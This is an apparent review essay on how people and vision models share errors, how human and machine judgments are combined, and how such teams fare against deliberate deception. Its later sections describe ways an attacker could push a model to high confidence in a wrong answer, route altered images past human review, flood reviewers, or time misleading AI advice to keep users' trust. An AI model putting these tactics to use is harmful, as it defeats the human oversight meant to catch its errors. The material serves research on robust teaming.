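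Under mild distortion, vision-language models and convolutional networks failed more like people than vision transformers did. Under strong distortion, vision-language models and transformers failed more like people than convolutional networks did, and κ for convolutional networks fell almost to zero on noisy and blurred photographs. (The paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and transformers, but its results and abstract both give the order used here.) Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like, though none came close to the agreement between two people.

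The vision-language models in this comparison were versions of CLIP and a related model, BLIP, not the models behind current chat assistants. Most of the other models were trained on ImageNet, while CLIP was trained on a far larger collection of captioned pictures, so the advantage could come from the captions, the amount of data or the design. Xu and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of design and training.

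Their ranking also depends on only four people for each level of distortion. When Klein, Meven and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in the 2021 results, the gap between people and models remained, but no model's κ differed clearly from its neighbours' in the ranking. Comparing families of models averages out some of this uncertainty, but it can't make up for having so few people. In their own experiment, Klein and colleagues found no reliable link between a network's design or training and its κ, though the least accurate networks also had the lowest κ.

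The second measure used by Xu and colleagues takes into account whether wrong labels match, which κ does not. On photographs with very low contrast, people largely failed on the same images but chose different wrong labels, and κ counts these failures as agreement. The difference matters in practice because two different answers show that at least one judge is wrong, while two identical wrong answers give no warning. When there are only two possible answers, such as "real" and "fake", judges who are both wrong always give the same one.

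### Shared errors in face recognition

In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo tested people and models on whether two photographs show the same person. They combined the scores of two face-recognition models into one answer for each pair, which was right more than 93% of the time. They then showed people all 363 pairs the models had got wrong and 180 they had got right. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers.

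People found the pairs that the models had got wrong harder than the others, and they were more likely to fail when each model had also been wrong on its own. But the overlap depended heavily on the type of error. The models had mistaken two different people for the same person in 126 pairs, and the human groups repeated that mistake on only 4.8% of them. When both photographs showed the same person, people wrongly said "different" about 30% of the time, and they tended to do so on pairs that the models had also got wrong.

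This pattern could come partly from a bias toward answering "different". Someone who gives that answer whenever they're unsure will correct many of a model's false matches and repeat many of its missed matches, without being any better at comparing faces. Bias can't explain the whole pattern, since people recognized most of the same-person pairs. Calculating d′ would show how much of the advantage comes from comparing faces better.

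The two models had also trained on the same collection of photographs and nearly always gave the same answer. People might share fewer errors, or different ones, with a model trained on other faces.

### When κ becomes unreliable

κ depends on having enough right and wrong answers from both judges. If both are perfect, the formula divides by zero. If only one is perfect, κ is 0 no matter how the other performs.

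Very high accuracy also makes κ unstable. Suppose two judges get the same 96 images right and the same one wrong, and each also misses one image that the other gets right. Their κ is 0.49. Klein and colleagues point out that adding a single image that both get wrong raises it to 0.66.

When a person scores near chance level, they are guessing, and the images they get right by luck have no connection with the ones a model finds easy. κ is therefore close to 0, but this doesn't show that the person and the model see differently.

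Klein, Meven and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 images per judge and aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, and never above 90%. In their simulations, 400 images left a margin of uncertainty about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and models. Some early experiments with silhouettes and line drawings used only 160 images.

The value of κ also depends on which images the judges see. For ResNet-50 and a CLIP transformer, Klein and colleagues found a κ of 0.67 on clear ImageNet photographs held back from training but 0.0 on clear photographs from the training set. A network may learn the right answers to particular training photographs, changing which ones it gets wrong. With heavy noise or blur, κ was almost the same for both sets.

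### Why noise may not predict deception

Noise and blur remove information that both people and models use to recognize objects, as does a fence that half hides a dog. People and models therefore make some of the same errors on these images. The designer of a deceptive image, however, can choose whom to fool, and so which row of the table the image will fall into.

The altered panda belongs in the row where only the model is wrong. An attacker can make more such images even if the person and the model make many of the same errors on noisy images. If the attack succeeds on every image, κ is exactly 0, because the formula gives 0 when one judge is always wrong, just as it does when one is always right.

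An attacker who wants to fool both judges needs images from the "both wrong" row, which contains 72 of the 1,000 images when κ is 0.4 and 20 when the errors are independent. Independent errors make such images rarer, but they offer little protection against an attacker who can search for these images and use only them.

Resisting noise and resisting attacks are also different abilities. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested five robust models and found that those with the strongest adversarial training did worst on randomly degraded photographs. Rotating a photograph by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%.

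A general resemblance to human vision doesn't reliably protect a model from adversarial images either. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* and found only a weak correlation between average similarity to human vision and resistance to these images. Certain tests of how models respond to texture and shape predicted resistance much better. The weak correlation fits the finding by Reznik and colleagues that the most robust models in their test were no more human-like than the others.

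Researchers can't calculate κ for some deceptive images, because it requires a correct answer for each picture. Klein and colleagues note that researchers would need another measure for pictures like inkblots, and the same is true of the patterned images that AlexNet confidently named. Forged scans and camouflaged vehicles have correct answers, so researchers could calculate κ for them. They would have to test people and models on the same forgeries or camouflage, because they can't substitute a value measured on noisy photographs of dogs and cars.

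## Combining human and machine judgments

A hybrid team combines the judgments of one or more people and one or more models into a single decision. This can improve accuracy on images that only the people or only the models judge correctly, but the correct answer isn't available when the team decides, so it needs some other indication of which judgment to trust.

A human-machine team shows complementarity when it is more accurate than either the person or the model alone. Being more accurate than just the person is a much easier standard to meet, since the person can do that by copying a better model.

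### Three ways to combine two answers

| Method | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Both judge every image, and a formula combines their answers according to their confidence | Errors that overlap little, and confidence that matches accuracy |
| Routing | The model answers when it is confident, and a person answers the rest | A model that is unsure where it tends to be wrong, and people who do better on those images |
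| Showing | The person sees the model's answer and makes the final decision | A person who can tell when the model is wrong |

Weighing takes the most human effort, because a person has to judge every image. Routing saves most of that effort, but nobody checks the images on which the model is confidently wrong. Showing people the model's answer needs no formula, but their judgment is no longer independent of the model's. In Groh and colleagues' deepfake experiment, for example, people did worse after seeing a confident wrong answer from the model.

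### Adding up the evidence

Suppose that a picture shows either a cat or a dog, and that both are equally likely beforehand. A person says "cat" with a confidence of 0.7, and a model says "dog" with a confidence of 0.9. To combine them, the team converts each probability of "dog" into log odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up:

log odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The model's 0.9 becomes ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. The person gives "dog" a probability of only 0.3, which becomes ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85. The sum is 1.35, which converts back to a probability of about 0.79. The team's answer is therefore "dog", with less confidence than the model had alone. If the person had also said "dog" at 0.7, the sum would have been about 3.04 and the team's confidence about 0.95.

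This sum is valid only if the two judges' errors are independent. If the same blur misled both of them, adding their log odds would count one piece of evidence twice. Their confidence also has to be calibrated, so that answers given at 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If the model is right only 70% of the time when it reports 0.9, its answer should have a weight of 0.85 instead of 2.20. The two judges' answers would then cancel out, leaving the team at 50%.

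A team can learn suitable weights from images whose correct answers it knows. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, did this with logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

evidence for an answer = β₀ + β_H·x_H + β_M·x_M

Here x_H is the person's confidence, positive if the person chose that answer and negative if not, and x_M is the same for the model. The fitting procedure sets the weights β_H and β_M, which are larger for a team member that is accurate and whose confidence is informative. Each additional team member adds one term.

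Confidence is essential in a team of two. Without it, the weights never change from one image to the next, so the team always gives the same answer as the judge with the larger weight. A team of three can improve even without confidence, because two members can outvote the third.

### How different the two judges can be

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when a person and a model make a good pair, and tested the result on images. They distorted 1,200 photographs from 16 categories at four levels of noise. Five convolutional networks and 145 people classified the pictures, and the people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

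The researchers used these answers to estimate how strongly two judges' confidence was correlated across images. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person and a network together therefore provide more independent information than two people or two networks.

Their theory gives each judge an ability, a, which measures how far the correct category stands out from the others in that judge's assessment, relative to the noise. With the noise set to 1, the ability of a person and a network together is

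r = √[(a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ·a_H·a_M) / (1 − ρ²)]

where ρ is the correlation between them. A higher correlation makes the pair less accurate as long as

min(a_M/a_H, a_H/a_M) > ρ

In words, the weaker judge's ability, as a fraction of the stronger judge's, has to exceed the correlation. If that fraction equals the correlation, r equals the stronger judge's ability, so the weaker judge adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.4, for example, a network with 40% of a person's ability would not help that person. If the network is even weaker, the formula again predicts a gain, but only if the team counts the network's vote for an answer slightly against that answer, to cancel shared errors. A real team would seldom know the correlation precisely enough to do that.

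Steyvers and colleagues also set a higher standard than beating the best member, requiring a person and a network together to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. With correlations of 0.33 for the mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks, their formulas imply that a weaker network needs at least about 79% of the person's ability, and a weaker person about 72% of the network's. With 16 categories, a network paired with a person who is right 87% of the time would have to be right at least about 71% of the time by itself. Even if the mixed pair's errors were completely unrelated, the minimum abilities would fall only to about 48% and 41%.

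The data were broadly consistent with this. Across 320 comparisons, pairs made up of a person and a network did best in a fairly narrow range where the two had similar accuracy. Within that range, pairing a person with a less accurate network could still work better than pairing two people. AlexNet, which had low accuracy on these images, was not always accurate enough for this.

On the noisiest images, these pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the formula used only the two chosen labels. Adding both judges' confidence raised this to 72.2%, and also correcting for the categories each judge tended to confuse raised it to 74.8%. The networks' confidence helped more than people's, probably because a network scored all 16 categories while a person gave one confidence rating.

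Yáñez and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures and reached a different conclusion about confidence. On the noisiest pictures, where most of the networks beat people, adding a person to one or two networks always improved accuracy. Leaving out confidence made no significant difference to teams that included a person. But a person could join any of five single networks or ten pairs, so most of these teams had three members and could gain from voting alone. The networks' confidence scores were also high most of the time, which made them less informative.

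In a text task from the same study, neuroscientists and language models had to tell a genuine research abstract from a version with altered results. Adding a person again helped every team of models, but the advantage here was not reliable without confidence scores.

### Sending uncertain images to a person

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, tested routing on small colour photographs from ten categories. Individual people classified about 82% of images correctly, and 13 networks classified between 84.5% and 90.0% correctly. Each network's accuracy rose steeply with its confidence, but people's accuracy on the same images hardly changed. People therefore did better than a network on images where it was unsure, even though they were worse overall.

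The routing rule replaced a network's answer with a person's whenever the network's confidence fell below about 0.6. The researchers compared this with giving the same images to a second network, and with a perfect rule that picks the correct answer whenever either judge has given it.

| Partner for a network that scores 85.0% alone | Routing by confidence | Perfect choice between the two |
|---|---|---|
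| One person | 90.1% | 95.8% |
| Majority vote of three people | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| The most helpful second network | 87.3% | 92.3% |

Adding one person to a network improved accuracy more than adding a second network did, although the second network was more accurate than the person. Combining three people with the network improved on the people's majority vote by only about two points, because that vote was already right 91.0% of the time. The best network also gained less from adding a person, rising from 90.0% to 92.7%.

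These networks were also less accurate than they could have been, because Liu and colleagues trained them on human-supplied labels, many of them wrong. They did this to imitate the faulty data that engineers often have to use. Networks trained on correct labels score extremely high on these photographs, which leaves much less room for a person's judgment to improve the results.

In *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 2,500 pictures, half with a camouflaged object and half showing only background. The task was to say whether each picture contained an object. To measure the model's uncertainty, they gave it one slightly altered copy of each picture and five heavily altered ones, with changes such as cropping, recolouring or covering part of the scene. The more the model's answers varied between copies, the less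 certain it was.

The system then passed the pictures with the least certain results to a person wearing an EEG cap, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Pictures appeared once a second, and software searched for the brain response that follows a rare target, so participants didn't have to press a button. This method was right 77% of the time on average across eight participants, while the model alone scored 89.9%.

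Even so, the team did better than the model:

| Share of pictures passed to a person | Average team accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.9% |
| 10% | 92.1% |
| 20% | 92.8% |
| 30% | 92.3% |
| 40% | 90.4% |

(The main comparison in the study gives a slightly lower team average, 92.6%.) The model's accuracy at different levels of certainty explains the pattern. On a separate set of pictures used to monitor training, the model scored only 53% on its least certain fifth, which is close to guessing, so a judge who was right 77% of the time was an improvement. The model scored about 90% on the next fifth, and replacing those answers made the team worse.

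The best participant's team reached 95.6%, but picking the best of eight people after the test overstates what a typical team could do. The test set was also small, at 250 pictures, so the average gain of 2.9 points is only about seven pictures.

The benefit also depended on the kind of mistake. When the model reported an object in an empty scene, people could easily see that nothing was there. When it missed a real object, people struggled to find it too. Yang and colleagues base this on examples they looked at and don't give counts. In the pictures used to monitor training, all ten objects the model missed were in the fifth of pictures it was least certain about, so routing would send such pictures to a person, who may still not see the object. A person and a model working together this way could spare a search party many false alarms without finding many more missing people.

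### Letting the person decide

Most experiments on human–AI teams have had a person see the AI's output and then make the final decision, rather than using weighing or routing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments on images, text and other material. More than 95% of the systems in those experiments worked this way.

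On average, the teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone but 0.23 below the better of the person and the AI. The teams beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but scored 0.54 below the AI when it was better.

One of the experiments they discuss, by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same procedure for a visual task and a text task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person who saw the AI's answer |
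|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. On the hotel reviews, people were barely better than guessing, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. The meta-analysis can't prove this explanation, but it fits both results. The explanation also limits what we can conclude from the overall average about weighing and routing, where the person doesn't have to decide when to overrule the AI.

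In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find 420 papers and extract their results. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

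Lack of practice may be part of the problem. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most didn't give participants a good chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Teams tended to beat their best member when people saw the AI's explanations and then the correct answers, but tended to do worse than their best member when people saw explanations without ever learning the correct answers. Because this compares different studies, it's a reason to test feedback directly, not yet evidence that feedback works.

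Another approach is to train the model for the person who will use it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, argue that people stop relying on a model that contradicts their confident answers, even if it is good at the images they find hard. Their simulation used photographs of dog breeds and everyday objects. Each simulated person kept any answer they were confident about. When unsure, they were more likely to accept the model's answer the more often it had agreed with their confident ones.

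The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time alone and 69.1% with help from an ordinary model. The most helpful system switched between two models, one trained to agree with people where they were confident and one trained on the images they found hard. It raised the team's accuracy to 75.1%. Yet this system was right 82.6% of the time by itself, so giving the simulated person the final say lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The method improves the advice a person will accept, but the team did not achieve complementarity because it was less accurate than the system alone.

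### Stronger models, mostly tested on text

The image experiments on weighing and routing used networks that were about as accurate as people, or sometimes much less accurate. Researchers have tested combining people's judgments with those of stronger, general-purpose models mainly on text.

The clearest gain comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI system and online participants judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable judgments that agreed. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time.

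On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people could also see the AI's search results and quotations from its sources.

Showing people quotations helped them on the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and did no harm on the others. When people also saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences where the AI was wrong.

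Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice, since the people who saw the quotations took part later and could have been in earlier rounds. In a further round, unaided people had improved so much that routing alone reached 90.3%, and the quotations no longer helped. The researchers picked the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave the highest accuracy on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the routing results.

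Two studies tried similar methods on a wider range of text tasks and found much less benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on expert knowledge, long documents and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting lies by an AI or unsafe plans in the records of AI agents.

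| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, by group vote | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Questions where only people were right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Perfect choice between the two | About 78% | 78.0% |
| Result of routing | 69.3% | On average, 0.3 points below the better of the two |

Xu and colleagues' rule for combining human and AI judgments scored 0.4 percentage points higher than the AI alone, a gain of about four of the 952 test questions. They acknowledge that their study was far too small to confirm an effect of that size. Even a perfect rule could have gained only about nine points. Their rule identified very few of the questions that only people got right, because the AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence did not predict its accuracy at all.

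Routing failed on average in the study by Shi and colleagues, although people and AI were almost equally accurate and there was more to gain. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and types of help, the average result was slightly negative, even though the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results. Some combinations gained, but no rule worked consistently across tasks. The fact-checking system succeeded because its confidence fell on the sentences it got wrong, while people's accuracy on those sentences fell much less.

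Help from the AI also removed some of the independence the team needed. In one condition, people saw three possible answers from the AI, in random order and with a short reason for each. On questions the AI had got wrong, the group vote was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. Accuracy rose on the questions the AI had got right, so people's overall score barely changed. The study didn't randomly assign people to groups, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. Shi and colleagues propose asking people for their own judgment before they see any advice, which would at least preserve an independent answer.

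## Human–AI teams facing a deliberate deceiver

Most experiments on human–AI teams measure how well people and models correct each other's accidental mistakes. A deceiver can choose images that cause mistakes the team would fail to correct.

Military writers nevertheless recommend such teams as a protection against deception. JAPCC's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, considers it essential to keep people involved in an AI's decisions or supervising them. It reasons that people who work with an AI can recognize an attack on it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

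1. What fools one member of the team usually spares the other.
2. The team can tell which member is wrong.
3. A deceiver can't cheaply fool both.
4. People keep judging for themselves after they see the model's answer.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a note on planning future forces, makes most of the points needed to argue that human–AI teams are harder to deceive, but its chapters on conflict and teaming don't draw that conclusion. The note reprints the altered panda, warns that altered data can fool an AI in ways too subtle for people to detect, and says that people and machines should make up for each other's weaknesses. The chapters recommend teams mainly for their better performance, citing two amateur chess players who used three computers to win a 2005 tournament open to grandmasters with computers. To detect deception, the note first suggests systems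 that compare different means of assessment and take a vote.

### Does a deception spare one member?

Elsayed and Mozer (2024) point out in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that small pixel changes can affect people as well, but much less than they affect a network.

Forged medical scans are a worse case for the team because they can fool both the person and the model. The altered mammograms misled the diagnostic model on most of the images it had classified correctly before they were altered, and radiologists who were looking for forgeries still missed many. Having a person check the scans therefore doesn't guarantee that a forgery will be caught.

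So the premise holds for attacks that exploit something only models respond to, but not for every deception.

### Confidence under attack

A team that weighs answers by confidence is easy to mislead if an attack makes the model very confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a picture shows a cat. A person says "cat" with a confidence of 0.7, but an attack makes the model answer "dog" with a confidence of 0.99. On the log-odds scale, the model adds ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.60 towards "dog", and the person adds ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 towards "cat". The difference is 3.75, so the team answers "dog" with a confidence of about 0.98. Even if five people each said "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 and the team counted their judgments as independent, it would still answer "dog".

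The model's confidence may match its accuracy on the ordinary images that the team used to set its weights, but an attack can make the model highly confident in a wrong answer. The network in the panda example was 57.7% confident in "panda" before the attack and 99.3% confident in "gibbon" afterwards. A team that weighted answers by their log odds would have given the network's answer a weight of about 0.31 before the attack and 4.95 after it.

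Capping the model's confidence doesn't help much. With a cap of 0.9, the team would still answer "dog", with a confidence of 0.79. The cap would have to be below 0.7 for the team to choose the person's answer, and the team would then lose much of the model's help on ordinary images.

Routing by confidence has a different weakness, because the person may never see the attacked picture. Under the rule that Liu and colleagues used, the altered cat picture would skip human review. An attacker could also lower the model's confidence on many harmless images, leaving people with too much to check.

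*DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing team members with "bait tasks", which are meant to expose a compromised AI or human analyst before it harms the team. These tasks could catch a member that has become unreliable in general, but probably not a sound model that misreads one altered picture, since it would still do well on the bait tasks.

### Disagreement as an alarm

A team could take a second look whenever a person and a model disagree. But people and models often disagree even when nobody is attacking them.

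Suppose a person and a model choose between two answers, and the person is right 80% of the time and the model 90%. If their error consistency (κ) is 0.4, they disagree on 15.6% of ordinary images. Suppose also that one image in 1,000 carries an attack that always fools the model but doesn't affect the person's accuracy.

| Type of image | Images | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 80 |
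| Ordinary | 99,900 | About 15,580 |
| Total | 100,000 | About 15,660 |

About one alarm in 196 comes from an attack. If each check took half a minute, the team would spend about 130 hours finding 80 attacks. The other 20 attacks would cause no alarm, because the person would happen to make the same mistake as the model.

The alarm becomes more useful as attacks become more common. If one image in ten were attacked, about 36% of the alarms would be genuine. The team could also react only when both members are confident and still disagree. If such disagreements occurred on 0.5% of ordinary images and half of the attacked ones, the team in the table would get about 550 alarms, 50 of them genuine, and would miss the other 50 attacks.

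Independent errors help a team correct accidental mistakes, but they make this problem worse. If κ were 0 instead of 0.4, the person and the model would disagree on 26% of ordinary images, causing about 26,000 false alarms.

A person also has to judge every image before the team can compare answers. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that people struggle to stay attentive when they only monitor a system, and that someone who hasn't been paying attention may not understand a problem in time to act.

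### What it costs to fool both

A deceiver often doesn't need to fool both the person and the AI. In the cat example, the person was right, but the team still answered "dog". The effort needed to fool both matters only if the team would act on the person's correct answer.

Camouflage designers who want to fool both people and detectors have to compromise, because changes that mislead the detector can make the object stand out to people. Someone forging a medical scan doesn't face the same compromise. If the forger convincingly erases a tumour, the doctor and the diagnostic model both lose the evidence they need.

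Forgery has also become easier. Radiologists who were shown fakes that general-purpose generators had made from real X-rays missed most of them. Detection software might still catch these fakes, but many detectors do badly on images from new generators.

### When an AI gives bad advice about faces

Even if an attack fools only the model, the person may accept the model's answer. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, tested how people respond to good and bad advice. In the main experiment, 1,260 people each judged 18 faces alone and then 18 new ones with help from a detector. A third of the faces were real, and the rest came from six GANs.

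People working alone were right about 56% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 59% when they saw an ordinary detector's decision, and to 61% when the detector had been trained to focus on the parts of a face that people find important. Heat maps of the areas that had influenced the detector didn't improve accuracy, whether people saw them alone or with the detector's decision.

The researchers then replaced the detector with labels they had generated to be right either 90% or 10% of the time. They told participants that the labels came from an AI but not how accurate it was. Each version had 50 new participants.

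| Accuracy of the supposed AI | People's accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 56.6% | 47.6% |

The bad advice didn't significantly lower people's accuracy. Boyd and colleagues conclude from the lower agreement that people noticed how poor the AI was and ignored it. Some of the difference in agreement would appear even if people ignored both the good and the bad AI. A person who ignores the AI and is right 56% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate AI about 55% of the time and with a 10% accurate one about 45% of the time. Actual agreement was about 8 points above this level for the good AI and 2 points above it for the bad one. That supports the conclusion, but less strongly than the raw figures suggest.

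People's independence also made them less accurate. They would have been right 90% of the time if they had always copied the good AI.

An AI that is wrong nine times out of ten is easier to catch than one that gives good advice most of the time and misleads people only when it matters. Overstating a deceptive AI's accuracy could also make people more likely to follow its advice. When the researchers told people that a 60%-accurate detector was 90% accurate, agreement with it rose from 55.7% to 59.6%.

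### The drone experiment

In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) found that misleading advice had a much stronger effect. They deceived people only through the AI's advice and didn't alter the images, so their experiment doesn't test adversarial images.

Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone. As the drone approached each object, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI had classified the object as a target and blue if it hadn't. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong and that they should decide for themselves. They had 2.5 seconds to answer and then rated their confidence. Half of the trials used simulated night-time light to make the task harder.

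Everyone took part alone. The researchers later simulated teams of two, four, six and eight by combining people's answers to the same trials. They also recorded electrical activity from each person's scalp and trained software to make predictions from the signals around the time the marker appeared.

The table gives the results for simulated teams of eight in the dim scenes.

| How the team decided | Correct on all trials | Correct when the AI was wrong |
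|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 42.6% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 91.1% | 54.4% |
| Brain signals only | 91.4% | 68.3% |
| Stated confidence and brain signals | 93.3% | 63.2% |

When the AI was right, the majority vote of eight people was correct 99.0% of the time. Together, these averages imply that the AI was wrong on about one trial in six. Its advice was usually good, unlike the advice in the face experiment, where the AI was 10% accurate.

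When the AI was wrong, larger teams did worse, with majority-vote accuracy falling from 46.5% for two people to 42.6% for eight. Voting improves accuracy when people are right more often than not and make their errors independently. Here the same marker pushed everyone towards the same error, and the average person was right only 43.5% of the time.

The study doesn't describe a condition without an AI, so we can't tell exactly how much the bad advice lowered accuracy. People had only two options, so scores below 50% suggest that the advice misled them. The simulation covers 24,310 different teams of eight, but it forms them all from the same 17 people, who never discussed their answers.

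Baker and colleagues argue that the brain registers what the object is before the AI's advice distorts the decision, which could explain why the brain signals did better than the votes. The 68.3% may be too high, though, because the researchers appear to have applied each person's software to all of that person's valid trials, including some used to train it. The best person in each simulated team still averaged 82.6% when the AI was wrong, although a real team wouldn't know in advance whom to trust.

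Several differences could explain why people resisted bad advice about faces but not about drone targets. Participants in the face experiment had to spend at least ten seconds on each picture and mark the areas that had influenced their decision. Participants in the drone experiment had much less time, and their AI was usually right. But time pressure can't be the only reason people follow a mistaken model, because many visitors to Groh and colleagues' deepfake website changed correct answers after seeing a model's mistaken prediction.

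### Timing an attack

If people lose trust in an AI after it makes mistakes, a deceiver might do better by attacking less often. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, explored this with a simulation. Their simulated person updates their trust after each task:

new trust = 0.8 × old trust + 0.2 × latest performance score

The person follows the AI if trust is at least 0.7 and otherwise decides alone. Suppose trust starts at 0.8 and an attack produces a performance score of 0.15. Trust falls to 0.67, so the person ignores the AI on the next task. If the AI then scores 0.85, trust rises to about 0.71 and the person follows it again.

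Across ten tasks, two attacks did more damage than any other number. They worked best on the first and last tasks, because the AI could regain the person's trust in between. Two attacks in a row were much less effective, because the person had stopped following the AI by the second.

No people took part, and the simulation assumes that an attack can never fool the person directly. It also assumes that the person is more accurate than the AI, at 90% versus 80%. The result follows from these assumptions and the trust formula, so it's a prediction to test on people.

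Fan and colleagues wrote the paper because they think research on attacks has neglected the people who use AI. They screened 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt with human factors in any depth. Their software first filtered the papers by keywords and similarity to chosen topics, so it may have missed some relevant papers, but their share would still be very small.

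### Team designs under attack

A team can at least preserve an independent answer by recording people's judgments before showing them the model's. The deepfake experiment by Groh and colleagues gives some evidence for this, because people judged the fake Kim Jong-un video more accurately before they saw the model's mistaken estimate than after. However, nobody had designed that video to attack the team. The team also has to use the first answer, for instance by requiring a further check when someone changes it.

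Another design would send each image to the team member that best resists the suspected type of manipulation. People would check for pixel changes that mislead a network, and software would check for generated faces. Separate tests of people and models support this division, but they don't measure how well the team would perform. The team would first have to identify the manipulation, and a deceiver could combine two kinds. If a generated face also carried a pixel pattern designed to fool the detector, sending it to the software would help the deceiver.

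Routing by confidence has been tested more fully, though only on ordinary images. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built models that classify a picture by matching small parts of it to training photographs. The models labelled the images for which their confidence was high, and people checked the models' answers on the rest. These teams were more accurate than people or models alone, both on everyday objects and on bird species.

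The researchers also tested the models on images altered to fool classifiers, but didn't show those images to people in the team experiment. One attack added a patch meant to make a network classify the image as a toaster. It reduced a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 55.0%, while the best of the new models scored 59.9%. On a collection of photographs with pixel changes made for the same purpose as the other alterations, to fool classifiers, the standard network scored 5.9% and the best new model 8.2%.

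These small gains also matter for teams that cross-check several models. The new models made their decisions differently but used features from the same type of trained network, so an attack on those features could affect them all. More varied models can help, but not reliably. For example, the camouflage pattern computed to fool YOLOv3 also worked well against a second detector but much less well against a third.

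Explanations might help people spot an attack, and Fan and colleagues suggest letting users ask for them. So far, the results depend on the type of explanation. Nguyen and colleagues found that showing the matching parts of photographs helped people reject the model's wrong answers, though again the images had not been attacked. In the face experiment, people who saw a heat map with the detector's decision agreed with the detector more but were less accurate than people who saw only the decision.
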